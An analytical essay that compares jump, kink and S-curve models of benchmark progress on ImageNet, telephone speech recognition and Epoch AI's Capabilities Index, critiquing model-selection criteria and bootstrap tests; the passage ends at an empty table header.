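The 2012 fall in error is by far the largest in percentage points, but only the third largest in log error. AlexNet made 36% fewer errors than the previous year's winner in 2012, compared with 43% fewer for GoogLeNet in 2014 and 47% fewer for ResNet in 2015. These three falls rank in the same order on the logit scale.

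In a model with one slope throughout and a jump at the 2012 contest, the choice of scale can reverse the sign of the jump. Fitting the model to the percentages gives a drop of 8.4 points, and the jump improves the fit so much that even the model's AICc is slightly lower than a straight line's (27.7 against 28.5). Fitting it to log error gives a jump of +0.07, which means that errors were about 7% higher from 2012 on than the earlier trend would imply.

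The estimated jump is positive because of the common slope. In log error the best common slope is −0.41 a year, and six of the eight scores that determine it date from 2012 or later. The midpoints of the first two contests and the last six are four years apart, so at that slope the average log error should have fallen by 1.64 from one group to the other. It fell by 1.57, which gives an estimated jump of +0.07. The standard error of the jump is about 0.21, so the data are compatible with a moderate jump in either direction. The slightly harder test of 2012 could account for all of the +0.07.

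AI Impacts found a large jump in the same scores because it extended a trend from only two data points, 2010 and 2011. By that trend, AlexNet's improvement equalled three years of earlier progress when error is measured in percentage points, four years using the logarithm of the error and six using its reciprocal. AI Impacts calls the shape of the curve before AlexNet "entirely ambiguous" and assumes a straight line for simplicity.

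A straight line through the raw percentages describes the whole series poorly, since it gives an error of −1.9% by 2017. A parabola that flattens out also fits the percentages better than the jump model does. Some of the apparent jump on that scale is just the slowing that must occur as errors approach zero. The remaining calculations therefore use log error.

### Fitting the curves

The table shows how well each curve fits the eight log errors. The jump and the jump plus kink both break at the 2012 contest. The kink bends at the 2011 contest, so the first year of faster progress is the one that ended with AlexNet. K counts the scatter as a parameter but not the break date. The cubic adds a t³ term to the parabola and is a rough substitute for an S-curve. The last row is a true logistic.

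| Curve | K | RSS | BIC | AICc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 3 | 0.145 | −25.8 | −20.1 |
| Jump | 4 | 0.143 | −23.9 | −10.9 |
| Kink | 4 | 0.092 | −27.4 | −14.4 |
| Jump plus kink | 5 | 0.090 | −25.5 | +4.1 |
| Parabola | 4 | 0.143 | −23.9 | −10.9 |
| Cubic | 5 | 0.032 | −33.8 | −4.2 |
| Logistic | 5 | 0.029 | −34.6 | −5.0 |

The line falls by 0.40 a year, so each winner makes about a third fewer errors than the last. The line fits worst in 2015, when ResNet's error was 3.57% and the line gives 4.6%. AlexNet's error is slightly above the line.

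The jump and the parabola reduce the RSS by less than 2%. The parabola is nearly straight because the series speeds up at the start and slows at the end, and a parabola can bend only one way.

The kink fits better, with errors falling by about 11% a year before the 2011 contest and 35% a year after it. But this improvement comes entirely from the first score. Only 2010 lies before the bend, so the first segment can pass exactly through that score, whatever its value. The fit is the same as a straight line through the seven scores from 2011 to 2017. Similarly, the first line of the jump plus kink passes exactly through 2010 and 2011, leaving only the other six scores to test the curve.

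In both the kink and the jump plus kink, errors start to fall faster with AlexNet, but the jump plus kink adds a one-time cut of about 32% in 2012. The kink has an RSS of 0.092 and the jump plus kink has one of 0.090, so the data give almost no reason to include the one-time cut or to rule it out.

Even the speed-up is uncertain when log error is the only evidence. Log error fell by 0.09 from 2010 to 2011, 0.31 less than the line's yearly fall. The scores scatter around the line by about 0.16, after allowing for its two fitted coefficients, so the difference between neighbouring scores varies by about 0.22. One year this slow is therefore not very unusual. The kink has a better BIC than the line, but the difference is equivalent to odds of only 2.2 to 1, and that assumes the analyst knew the kink's date beforehand. If the date counts as a fitted parameter, the kink's BIC rises to −25.3, slightly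 worse than the line's.

### Why BIC and AICc disagree

The cubic beats the line by 55 to 1 under BIC but loses to it by about 2,700 to 1 under AICc. Both criteria use the same residuals, so the results differ only because AICc penalizes the cubic's two extra coefficients more heavily.

Replacing the line with the cubic cuts the RSS by a factor of 4.6, which lowers n ln(RSS/n) by 12.2. BIC adds a penalty of ln 8, or about 2.1, for each parameter. The cubic's two extra coefficients add 4.2, so its BIC is lower than the line's by about 8. Under AICc, the total penalty at n = 8 is 12 for the line's three parameters and 40 for the cubic's five. The difference of 28 is more than twice the gain in fit, so AICc favors the line. The cubic would have had to cut the RSS by a factor of 33 to match the line's AICc.

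BIC makes no correction for small samples, and with eight scores AICc's correction is so large that almost no five-parameter curve could be selected. An ordinary F-test, which is exact in small samples if the residuals are independent and normal, gives an answer between the two. If the line were true, the cubic would improve on it this much by chance about 5% of the time. That figure doesn't account for the cubic having been chosen after the scores were seen to form an S.

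The cubic is almost flat in 2010, steepest between the 2013 and 2014 contests, and almost flat again in 2017. The logistic has the same shape and levels off at errors of 33% and 1.9%. Outside evidence also gives some reason to expect an S-shaped curve with a lower limit near 1.9%. Russakovsky and colleagues examined GoogLeNet's results on 1,500 test images and found about 5 images with wrong labels. They attributed another 24 mistakes to images that contained several objects, with little sign of which one the label referred to. Together these make up 1.9% of the sample. Later programs could still guess some of these labels correctly, so 1.9% is not a strict floor, and the exact agreement with the logistic is a coincidence. But these cases suggest that the slower progress of 2016 and 2017 was partly due to the test.

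The cubic is useful only for describing the eight years it was fitted to. It cannot be the real shape of the trend, because it turns upward soon after the 2017 contest and gives an error rate of about 4% for 2019 and 10% for 2020.

### Forecasting the later winners

The cubic best forecasts the scores from 2015 to 2017 when each curve is fitted only to the five scores from 2010 to 2014. Its root-mean-square error is 0.10 in the log of the error rate, compared with 0.25 for the line. It forecasts 4.2%, 2.9% and 2.4%, and the winners scored 3.57%, 2.99% and 2.25%.

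This no longer looks like strong support for an S-curve when the test moves forward a year. The next table shows the same test with the first six scores and then with the first seven. The last column is the average of the three errors.

| Curve | Fitted to 2014 | Fitted to 2015 | Fitted to 2016 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| Jump | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
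| Kink | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| Jump plus kink | 0.18 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| Parabola | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.42 | 0.71 |
| Cubic | 0.10 | 0.71 | 0.21 | 0.34 |

Adding ResNet's score lowers the cubic's forecast for 2017 from 2.4% to 0.9%, and its error is then almost five times the line's. Adding the 2016 result raises the forecast back up to 2.8%. If the cubic had captured the real pattern in 2014, one more score should not have changed its forecast so much.

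The cubic fit is unstable because it estimates four coefficients from five scores, which leaves only one degree of freedom. Its forecast for 2017 therefore depends heavily on small differences between the early scores. A 1% change in the 2013 error moves that forecast by about 19% in the opposite direction.

A change of that kind could easily have occurred, because AlexNet's team and Clarifai also submitted entries trained with outside data, which had errors of 15.3% in 2012 and 11.2% in 2013. If the record series includes these entries, the cubic fitted to results through 2014 forecasts 6.7% for 2017, and its average forecast error over the three years rises from 0.10 to 0.72. The average errors of the line and the kink hardly change, at 0.22 and 0.17. The cubic's success in the first test was therefore mostly luck.

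A true logistic would have been no more useful in 2014. Many logistics fit the first five scores almost equally well but level off at different error rates. Three of them, with RSS values between 0.013 and 0.014, predict 2017 error rates of 0.7%, 1.2% and 2.5%. An analyst could not have known which one to use until progress began to slow.

Over all three cutoffs, the straight line forecasts best, although it has the second-worst result in the first test. The slowdown after 2015 helps it. The curves with a break at AlexNet give more weight to the fast years from 2012 to 2015, so they forecast a larger fall in errors than occurred. The three tests are weak evidence because they overlap and have only three, two and one scores to predict. They also provide little evidence about what happened in 2012, because every cutoff comes later.

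### Dating the kink

The fits so far place the kink at 2011 because of what is known about AlexNet. A change-point posterior shows how well the scores alone could locate it. The prior allows exactly one kink and gives equal probability to each of the six contests from 2011 to 2016. With vague priors on the level, slopes and scatter, the marginal likelihood of each date is roughly proportional to RSS^(−2.5), where 2.5 is half the difference between the number of scores (eight) and the number of coefficients (three).

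The full formula also includes a determinant that measures how precisely the scores fix the coefficients for each date. The last column accounts for this factor, assuming a flat prior on the change of slope.

| Kink at | RSS | Change of slope | Probability | With the determinant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 0.092 | −0.30 | 32% | 43% |
| 2012 | 0.117 | −0.13 | 17% | 14% |
| 2013 | 0.133 | −0.07 | 13% | 8% |
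| 2014 | 0.145 | 0.00 | 10% | 6% |
| 2015 | 0.129 | +0.10 | 14% | 11% |
| 2016 | 0.130 | +0.16 | 14% | 18% |

The date that fits AlexNet is the most probable, but it has less than half of the probability in either column. The determinant gives more weight to dates at the two ends, where a single score fixes one of the slopes and the data test the kink least.

A negative change of slope means that errors started to fall faster, and a positive one means that they started to fall more slowly. The kinks at 2015 and 2016 are slowdowns, not alternative dates for the speed-up at the start, and together they have more than a quarter of the probability. Because the model allows only one kink, it can fit either the speed-up at the start or the slowdown at the end, but not both.

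These probabilities also assume that a kink exists. BIC gives an approximate Bayes factor for a kink at each date against the straight line. The factor is 2.2 for 2011, 0.8 for 2012 and lower for the other four dates. The average over all six is 0.84, so an analyst who began with even odds on a kink would end with a probability of 46%.

The record series leaves out the second-placed teams, whose progress sped up in 2013 rather than 2012. Their log error fell by 0.17 in 2012 and by 0.70 in 2013, when most teams had switched to deep networks. The runner-up's error in 2012 was 26.2%, slightly worse than the winning score of 2011, so without AlexNet there would have been no new record that year.

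ResNet won in 2015 by only 0.01 percentage points, so that year's fall in log error, the largest of the period, would have been almost the same without it. The top two teams stayed close afterwards, finishing 0.04 points apart in 2016 and 0.23 points apart in 2017.

The contest also grew, from 29 entries in 2012 to 81 in 2013 and 157 in 2015, according to Park and colleagues. The best of 157 attempts will usually beat the best of 29 even if the average attempt is no better, so some of the fast progress after AlexNet may have come from more people trying. If one team introduced a method and the others adopted it over the next year or two, while the contest was growing, the record could bend gradually even though the method first appeared on an exact date.

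## Telephone speech recognition before and after 2011

ImageNet has only two scores from before AlexNet, too few to show how fast errors were falling before deep learning. Telephone speech has a longer record from that period, because researchers were already testing programs on recorded conversations in the 1990s and did not use deep networks for the task until 2011.

The usual measure is the word error rate. A scoring program lines up the system's transcript with one made by people, then counts the words replaced (S), left out (D) and added (I). The rate is (S + D + I)/N, where N is the number of words in the human transcript. If the speaker said "I went to the bank" and the system printed "I want the bank now", there is one error of each kind, so the rate is 3/5, or 60%.

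Hub5 2000 is a test set from an evaluation that NIST, the US standards agency, ran in March 2000. Half of its speakers come from Switchboard, a collection of calls between strangers on an assigned topic, and half from CallHome, a collection of calls between relatives and friends. The scores below are for the Switchboard part, which contains 2.1 hours of speech, 40 speakers and about 21,400 words, according to *The IBM 2015 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System* (Saon, Kuo and colleagues, 2015).

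### The scores on one test set

Cambridge University produced the two earliest scores. *New Features in the CU-HTK System for Transcription of Conversational Telephone Speech* (Hain, Woodland and colleagues) describes the March 2000 system, and *Automatic Transcription of Conversational Telephone Speech* (Hain, Woodland and colleagues, 2003) describes its April 2002 successor. Microsoft produced the first deep network on this test, described in *Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks* (Seide, Li and Yu, 2011). A comparison by Saon and colleagues includes the 2013 and 2014 scores, from teams under Karel Veselý and IBM's Hagen Soltau.

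IBM and Microsoft then traded the lead. The 2016 sources are *The IBM 2016 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System* (Saon, Sercu and colleagues, 2016) and *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (Xiong, Droppo and colleagues, 2016). The 2017 sources are IBM's *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (2017) and *The Microsoft 2017 Conversational Speech Recognition System* (2017).

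| Year | System | Hours of training speech | Word error rate (%) | Fall in log error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | Cambridge | 265 | 19.3 | – |
| 2002 | Cambridge | 282 | 16.4 | 0.16 |
| 2011 | Microsoft, first deep network | 309 | 16.1 | 0.02 |
| 2013 | Veselý's team | about 300 | 12.6 | 0.25 |
| 2014 | IBM, Soltau's team | 262 | 10.4 | 0.19 |
| 2015 | IBM | 1,975 | 8.0 | 0.26 |
| 2016 | IBM | about 2,000 | 6.6 | 0.19 |
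| 2016 | Microsoft | about 2,000 | 5.8 | 0.13 |
| 2017 | IBM | about 2,000 | 5.5 | 0.05 |
| 2017 | Microsoft | about 2,000 | 5.1 | 0.08 |

The 2002 score may overstate the system's accuracy, because by then Cambridge was using the 2000 conversations as development data and could adjust the system to them. The effect was probably small, since the system's error over all types of call was 24.2% on the development set and 23.9% on fresh calls. The audio was certainly the same as in the 2000 evaluation. *CU-HTK April 2002 Switchboard system* (Woodland, Evermann and colleagues, 2002) lists the 40 Switchboard speakers of that evaluation among the development data, and the first recognition pass, carried over from 1998, has an error rate of 31.7% in both Cambridge reports.

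From March 2000 to August 2011, the best system's log error fell by 0.18, or 0.016 a year, which means 1.6% fewer errors each year. Over the next six years it fell by 1.15, or 0.19 a year, which means about 17% fewer errors each year.

The table has no scores for 2001, 2003 to 2010, or 2012. A formal fit like those for ImageNet would depend mostly on how the analyst filled the nine-year gap just before the supposed break, so simple arithmetic is less misleading here.

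### Progress in the missing years

Groups kept improving their systems after 2002 but reported results on newer test sets, which has led to a misleading history. Saon and colleagues' 2015 paper lists error rates of 43% in 1995, 19.3% in 2000 and 15.2% in 2004 as if they formed one series. *Advances in Speech Transcription at IBM under the DARPA EARS Program* (Chen, Kingsbury and colleagues, 2006) gives 15.2% as the error rate on calls from the 2004 evaluation. The same system had an error rate of 16.1% on the 2003 evaluation and 13.0% on another set of calls. The difference between 13.0% and 16.1% is 0.21 in log error, more than the whole fall on Hub5 2000 between 2000 and 2011.

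Comparisons within a single test set avoid this problem. The next table gives four such comparisons from before 2005. The yearly rates for the last two assume a year and a half between evaluations.

| Period | Test set | Change in error (%) | Yearly fall in log error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998–2000 | 1998 evaluation | 39.5 to 35.0 | 0.08 |
| 2000–2002 | Hub5 2000, Switchboard part | 19.3 to 16.4 | 0.08 |
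| 2003–2004 | 2003 evaluation | 20.4 to 16.1 | 0.16 |
| 2003–2004 | EARS progress set | 17.5 to 13.5 | 0.17 |

The last row comes from *The 2004 BBN/LIMSI 20xRT English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System* (Prasad, Matsoukas and colleagues, 2005), which reports an error rate of 13.5% and a relative improvement of 22.8%. Near the end of EARS, a US defence research programme that ran from 2002 to 2004, errors were falling almost as fast as they did in the deep-learning years.

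### What the first deep network beat

Older systems used mixtures of Gaussian curves to judge how well each short slice of audio matched each speech sound. Seide, Li and Yu used a deep network instead. With the same 309 hours of training speech, the error rate on the Switchboard part of Hub5 2000 fell from 23.6% to 16.1%, a 32% reduction that was nearly as large as AlexNet's.

But the 23.6% was the team's own baseline. Cambridge had set the record of 16.4% nine years earlier, and the network beat it by 0.3 points, or about 64 words. A score near 16% on this test would have a standard error of 0.25 points even if word errors were independent, and the real figure is larger because errors cluster by speaker. The gain is therefore too small to show that the first deep network was better than the old record holder.

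Microsoft's 2011 result came from a much simpler system than Cambridge's 2002 one. The Cambridge system made six passes over the speech, adapted itself to each speaker, combined six outputs and needed about 320 seconds of computing for each second of audio. Microsoft's made a single pass and did not adapt to the speaker. At its second pass, the nearest equivalent stage, the Cambridge system had an error rate of 20.1%. In a series restricted to such simple systems, the error rate would fall by a fifth in 2011, but it barely falls in the series of overall records.

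On other calls, the network did worse than older systems. Seide and colleagues reported an error rate of 18.5%, against 27.4% for their baseline, on the half of the 2003 evaluation that came from Fisher, a newer collection of calls. Eight years earlier, *CU-HTK Fast System Description* (Evermann, Kim and colleagues, 2003) had reported 18.4% on the same half with a stripped-down system. IBM's 2004 system scored 16.1% on the entire 2003 evaluation, including the half that was much harder for the Cambridge system. *Scalable minimum Bayes risk training of deep neural network acoustic models* (Kingsbury, Sainath and Soltau, 2012) reported 16.4% for its best deep network on the easier Fisher half alone.

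These overlaps allow a rough estimate of the missing 2004 score on Hub5 2000. Cambridge's fast 2003 system and its full 2002 system had nearly the same error rate on comparable Switchboard calls (19.9% and 19.8%), so the fast one would probably have scored near 16.4% on Hub5 2000. IBM's 2004 system made 27% fewer errors than the fast system on the 2003 evaluation, and the same reduction gives 12% on Hub5 2000. Part of IBM's advantage came from extra training speech, mostly Fisher calls, which may have helped less on Switchboard. Removing the whole 14% gain that Chen and colleagues attribute to extra data raises the estimate to 14%.

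At either figure, the 2011 network was much less accurate than the best system at the time. The record would have fallen by 0.07 to 0.11 a year from 2000 to 2004, then by only 0.01 to 0.02 a year until Veselý's or Soltau's team set a new record in 2013 or 2014.

### Jump, kink or S-curve

A jump in 2011 doesn't fit the data, because the record error rate barely moved that year and afterwards fell much faster than it had before. If it had kept falling from 16.1% at the 2000 to 2002 rate of about 8% a year, the best system of August 2017 would have had an error rate of about 10%. At the slower average rate of 2000 to 2011, it would have had 14.6%. The actual figure was 5.1%.

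From 2011 onward, a kink fits much better. A straight line in log error from the 2011 score to the last one of 2017 gives 11.0% for 2013, 9.6% for 2014 and 7.8% for 2015, compared with actual scores of 12.6%, 10.4% and 8.0%. The fit before 2011 is the problem. A line through the 2000 and 2002 scores would have reached 7.9% by August 2011, half the actual score. One kink can describe the published scores only if the slope before it averages two years of fast progress with the next nine years, which have no published scores. If the 2004 estimate is about right, the model needs at least two kinks, one for a slowdown after 2004 and one for a speed-up some time between 2011 and 2014.

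An S-curve in log error fits the years after 2011 best. Log error fell by 0.12 a year from 2011 to 2013, by 0.26 a year from then until May 2015, and by 0.20 a year from then until August 2017. Progress then almost stopped. *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark* (2022) gives 4.3% as the best published result, a further fall of only 0.17 in nearly five years. If the kink's slope had continued, the error rate would have been about 2%.

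The levelling off was to be expected, given human performance on the same recordings. Xiong and colleagues measured an error rate of 5.9% for professional transcribers on the Switchboard part, not significantly different from their system's 5.8%. A study by IBM and the transcription company Appen, which used more listening passes and let transcribers hear each utterance in context, found 5.1%. An older estimate, from other data, was about 4%. None of these figures is a strict lower limit, since a machine can make fewer errors than a careless transcriber, but some words on a telephone line are unclear to everyone, and the reference transcript gives only one reading. IBM's *On the limit of English conversational speech recognition* describes its results as practically at the limit of the benchmark.

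In 2015, Saon and colleagues extrapolated "from historical trends" and expected systems to match the human error rate, then put at 4%, within ten years. The choice of curve mattered to this forecast. In their own history, the error rate fell from 43% in 1995 to 8.0% in 2015, an average fall of 0.084 a year in its natural log. The scores from 2011 to 2015 give a fall of 0.187 a year, more than twice as fast.

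| Forecast from May 2015 | August 2017 (%) | June 2022 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Trend since 1995 | 6.6 | 4.4 |
| Trend since 2011 | 5.3 | 2.1 |
| Actual | 5.1 | 4.3 |

The steeper trend predicted error rates nearly correctly for the first two years, but its prediction was far too low after seven. The long trend's predictions were too high at first and then almost exact. That later accuracy was partly luck, because the trend mixes test sets and doesn't account for a floor on the error rate. Someone who checked the forecasts against only the first two years would have concluded that the kink was permanent.

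### Taking the break date from the history of the technology

The 2011 date is when a method was published, so an analyst could have chosen it without seeing any later error rates. Because nobody searched the scores to find the date, a change of slope in 2011 adds one parameter to the model but no penalty for the search.

Fixing the date this way also makes the explanation testable. If deep networks had caused a jump in the record, it should have appeared in 2011, and it did not. An analyst free to move the date could have placed a jump in 2013, when the record fell by 3.5 points, and attributed it to the arrival of deep learning.

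Outside history does not always supply a single date, though. The first paper to use deep networks on this test appeared in 2011. *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition* (Hinton, Deng and colleagues, 2012) presented the shared views of four research groups on the new method, and the first clear improvement on the published record came in 2013. Trying all three dates and keeping the one that fits best would reintroduce the search over dates. The choice makes little difference here to the later slope, which is 0.19 a year from 2011 and 0.23 a year from 2013. It matters more for identifying the cause, because a date taken from the history of deep networks does not show what else changed at the same time.

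### Other explanations for the faster fall

More training speech cannot explain why progress first sped up. From 2011 to 2014 the record error rate fell from 16.1% to 10.4% with no increase in hours of training speech. IBM had also trained on 2,100 hours as early as 2004, so the larger collections were available long before the speed-up.

More data helped in 2015, when IBM increased its training speech from 262 to 1,975 hours. A fused pair of networks had an error rate of 10.5% with the smaller collection and 9.6% with the larger one, although the larger run also used networks with many more outputs. Better language models, which judge how likely a string of words is, then cut the error rate of IBM's best acoustic model from 9.3% to 8.0%. The extra speech therefore explains perhaps a third of that year's fall. IBM later reached 5.0% with the 300-hour collection alone, slightly better than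 Microsoft's 2017 score with nearly seven times as much speech.

Combining several systems is an even weaker candidate, because the practice is older than the break and its benefit hardly changed. Combination cut the error rate of Cambridge's best single output from 20.3% to 19.3% in 2000 and from 17.2% to 16.4% in 2002. It cut the error rate of IBM's best single network from 9.9% to 9.4% in 2015. Each of these was a relative reduction of about 5%. The 2011 network was not combined with other systems, and a similar reduction would have brought its error rate to about 15.3%. That would make the 2011 step slightly larger and the slope after it slightly gentler.

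Changes in research attention are harder to rule out as an explanation. The yearly contests on telephone speech gave way to other work after 2004. *The IBM Attila Speech Recognition Toolkit*, by Soltau, Saon and Kingsbury, lists evaluation results from 2004 to 2009, all for broadcast news in Arabic, Chinese and English. In 2015, Saon and colleagues called Switchboard the de facto standard testbed and dated that status from the first deep-network results. Deep networks and renewed interest in the benchmark therefore arrived together. Error rates may have stayed flat partly because few people were trying to beat the record, then fallen steeply partly because many were trying at once. The error rates alone cannot separate the effect of the new method from the effect of increased attention.

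Reuse of the test set may also have made the later scores look better than they should. *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark* quotes an admission from the paper behind the 4.3% that "most of the speakers appear in the training data" and that its settings were tuned on the test set. If familiar voices had driven the fall in errors, the fall should have been much smaller on CallHome, where the style of speech differs from nearly all of the training data. But between 2013 and March 2017 the CallHome error fell from 24.1% to 10.3%, a drop of 0.85 in log error, compared with 0.83 on Switchboard. Familiar voices may have lowered the Switchboard error rates throughout, but they do not explain how fast those rates fell. Tuning could have helped on both parts, since researchers had been reporting scores on both since 2000.

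## The Epoch Capabilities Index and the 2024 kink

The telephone-speech record broke off whenever researchers moved to a new set of calls. Language model benchmarks need replacing even sooner, because the best models often score near 100% within a year or two of a benchmark's release. The ECI joins many short-lived benchmarks into one long record by estimating how hard each one is.

### One scale for models and benchmarks

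Like Epoch AI's mathematics index, the ECI uses item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who sat different exams. The ECI treats each benchmark as a single question, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives a model's expected score as

score = 1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. To go from 20% to 80%, a model needs about 35 more ECI points on WeirdML and only about 13 on ARC-AGI.

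Epoch AI has to estimate capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, from a table of scores that is mostly empty. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* used 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. The benchmarks can be placed on one scale because some models took more than one of them. If several models took both an easy benchmark and a hard one, their scores show how much harder the second is. An analyst can then compare an old model tested only on the easy benchmark with a new one tested only on the hard one.

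The scores do not determine the scale's zero or its unit. Adding ten to every capability and difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling them while halving the slopes. Fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 sets both the zero and the unit. These two models therefore have no uncertainty interval, and every other model's interval describes its position relative to these two.

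A gain of 15 points a year therefore has no meaning by itself, as Epoch AI points out, but if the slope doubles, progress on this scale has become faster. The ratio between the slopes does not depend on the two anchors, though it does depend on the assumed logistic curve. The *Rosetta Stone* paper also tested a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, which did about as well as the logistic curve in cross-validation, so the spacing between models is somewhat uncertain, and so is any change of slope.

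### Seventeen records

The index normally leaves out models from before 2023, which have few benchmark scores. For its December 2025 analysis, Epoch AI included older models with as few as three scores, though every record holder had at least four. The analysis starts in December 2021 because only two models from 2019 and 2020 qualified.

The table below lists the 17 records among the 149 models. The last column gives the distance of each score from the best-fitting kinked line, in ECI points.

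| Date | Model | ECI | 90% interval | Distance from the kinked line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 Dec 2021 | Gopher (DeepMind) | 104.0 | 82–110 | −5.9 |
| 13 Dec 2021 | GLaM (Google) | 109.0 | 89–116 | −1.1 |
| 28 Jan 2022 | Megatron-Turing (Microsoft, NVIDIA) | 110.0 | 94–127 | −1.2 |
| 15 Mar 2022 | GPT-3.5 (OpenAI) | 118.6 | 104–122 | +6.4 |
| 14 Mar 2023 | GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 125.8 | 115–133 | +5.3 |
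| 29 Feb 2024 | Claude 3 Opus (Anthropic) | 126.6 | 118–131 | −1.9 |
| 9 Apr 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo (OpenAI) | 127.3 | 117–130 | −2.2 |
| 13 May 2024 | GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 128.3 | 118–131 | −2.5 |
| 24 May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Pro (Google) | 132.3 | 125–134 | +1.0 |
| 12 Sep 2024 | o1-mini (OpenAI) | 136.4 | 131–138 | +0.4 |
| 17 Dec 2024 | o1 (OpenAI) | 142.3 | 140–144 | +2.2 |
| 9 Apr 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 144.0 | 141–146 | −0.9 |
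| 16 Apr 2025 | o3 (OpenAI) | 146.8 | 144–149 | +1.6 |
| 10 Jun 2025 | o3-pro (OpenAI) | 148.8 | 147–154 | +1.2 |
| 7 Aug 2025 | GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 150.0 | – | 0.0 |
| 7 Oct 2025 | GPT-5 Pro (OpenAI) | 150.3 | 148–153 | −2.2 |
| 18 Nov 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 154.0 | 152–158 | −0.3 |

The intervals for the first three models are 27 to 33 points wide, while o1's is 4 points wide. The interval for Megatron-Turing extends above GPT-4's score. In its announcement, Epoch AI advised caution with any estimate from before 2023.

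### The search for a break

Epoch AI spread its 5,000 candidate break dates between the 10th and 90th percentiles of the record dates, so its search could not find a break near either end. The best-fitting date was 8 April 2024, the day before GPT-4 Turbo's release. Before that date, the top score rose by 8.3 points a year. Afterwards it rose by 15.5 points a year, 1.85 times as fast. A single straight line through all 17 records rises by 10.9 points a year.

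Epoch AI later corrected its fitting method. It had fitted the kink's two segments separately and then moved the second up or down to meet the first, which made the second fit worse than necessary. Fitting both together changed the slopes by about 0.1 points a year and moved the best-fitting date for the kink by one day, from 9 April to 8 April.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* describes a similar search that also put the break in April 2024. The slopes before and after the break were 0.352 and 0.689 on the paper's own scale, or roughly 8 and 16 ECI points a year. The two analyses share most of their models and benchmarks, so this is not independent confirmation.

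The paper also tested its search on simulated histories in which progress never sped up. The search reported an acceleration in 38% of them on average, ranging from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. It reported one whenever the second slope exceeded the first by a set factor, with no penalty for the extra parameters. The paper calls the method ad hoc and recommends it only for flagging possible accelerations that need other evidence.

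### Correcting for a small sample

Epoch AI's December analysis penalised the kink for its extra parameters, counting two for the line and four for the kink, including the break date. The AIC and BIC values below for those two curves are Epoch AI's. The other figures come from refitting the same 17 scores.

| Curve | RSS | AIC | BIC | AICc, variance not counted | AICc, variance counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
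| Line | 237 | 48.8 | 50.4 | 49.6 | 52.6 |
| Kink | 138 | 43.6 | 47.0 | 47.0 | 51.1 |
| Parabola | 180 | 46.1 | 48.6 | 47.9 | 51.4 |

The evidence ratio for the kink over the line is 13.5 under AIC, and the difference in BIC corresponds to a Bayes factor of 5.7. With Epoch AI's parameter counts, the small-sample correction in AICc adds 0.9 to the line's AIC and 3.3 to the kink's, which lowers the evidence ratio to 3.8.

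Epoch AI's parameter counts leave out the variance of the residuals, which Burnham and Anderson say to include. The omission doesn't affect comparisons by AIC or BIC, because it lowers every curve's score by the same amount. It does affect comparisons by AICc, whose correction grows faster than the number of parameters. With the variance included, the line has three parameters, the kink has five, and the ratio is 2.2. The kink still scores better, but by Burnham and Anderson's rule of thumb the line would also have substantial support.

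An ordinary F-test gives a p-value of roughly 3%, but only by treating the break date as an ordinary parameter.

All these calculations assume the same scatter throughout the record, but the scatter is larger before the break. The root-mean-square distance from the kinked line is about 4.3 points for the six scores before the break and about 1.6 for the eleven after it. Gopher, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 account for three-quarters of the kinked line's RSS.

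Epoch AI reports that its conclusions do not change substantially without the models from before 2023. But refitting only the 13 records from GPT-4 onward makes the case for a kink much stronger. In this fit, the slope is about 1 point a year until February 2024 and 16 points a year afterwards. The kink model's AICc is 11 lower than the straight line's, counting the variance as a parameter.

But GPT-4's score is then the only one before the bend, so the first segment can pass exactly through it, as it did through the 2010 ImageNet score. If GPT-4's score were 114.6, the bottom of its interval in December 2025, the straight line's AICc would be about 8 lower than the kink's. A score that low now looks unlikely, because the interval in Epoch AI's September 2026 data starts at 120.8. At 120.8, the kink's AICc would be about 3 lower than the straight line's.

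### What resampling can show

Epoch AI also tested the kink on resampled data. It drew 17 records at random from the original 17, with replacement, so some appeared more than once and others not at all. Across 2,000 such samples, the kink had the lower AIC 90% of the time and the lower BIC about 80% of the time. Epoch AI took this as a sign that the break was fairly robust.

The win rates are biased in favour of a kink, and they are not probabilities that the trend has one. *Pitfalls of hypothesis tests and model selection on bootstrap samples* (Janitza, Binder and Boulesteix, 2014) explains the bias. Even if the true trend is straight, the observed scores will bend a little by chance. Every resample keeps that bend and adds more random variation, and the more flexible curve fits both. In one of the paper's examples, a test that should wrongly reject the simpler model 5% of the time did so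 17% of the time on resampled data.

They describe a correction, derived for another kind of model, that raises AIC's penalty from 2 to 3 per parameter. Because the kink has two extra parameters, it would then win a resample only if its ordinary AIC were better by more than 2 points.

The win rates also add almost nothing to the original comparison, because an analyst could have predicted them from it without resampling. The kink lowers n ln(RSS/n) by 9.2 in the real data. If the break date behaved like an ordinary parameter, the improvement in the resamples would roughly follow a noncentral chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom and a noncentrality of 9.2. The kink should then win 89% of the time on AIC and 80% on BIC, which is almost exactly what Epoch AI found.

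Another problem with drawing records with replacement is that a repeated record counts as a new measurement. A typical resample of 17 contains only about 11 different models. GPT-4, the only record from 2023, is missing from 36% of resamples, and those resamples have no scores between March 2022 and February 2024.

For its confidence intervals, Epoch AI resampled the dataset and worked out a new record series each time. The 90% intervals were:

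| Quantity | Lower end | Upper end |
|---|---|---|
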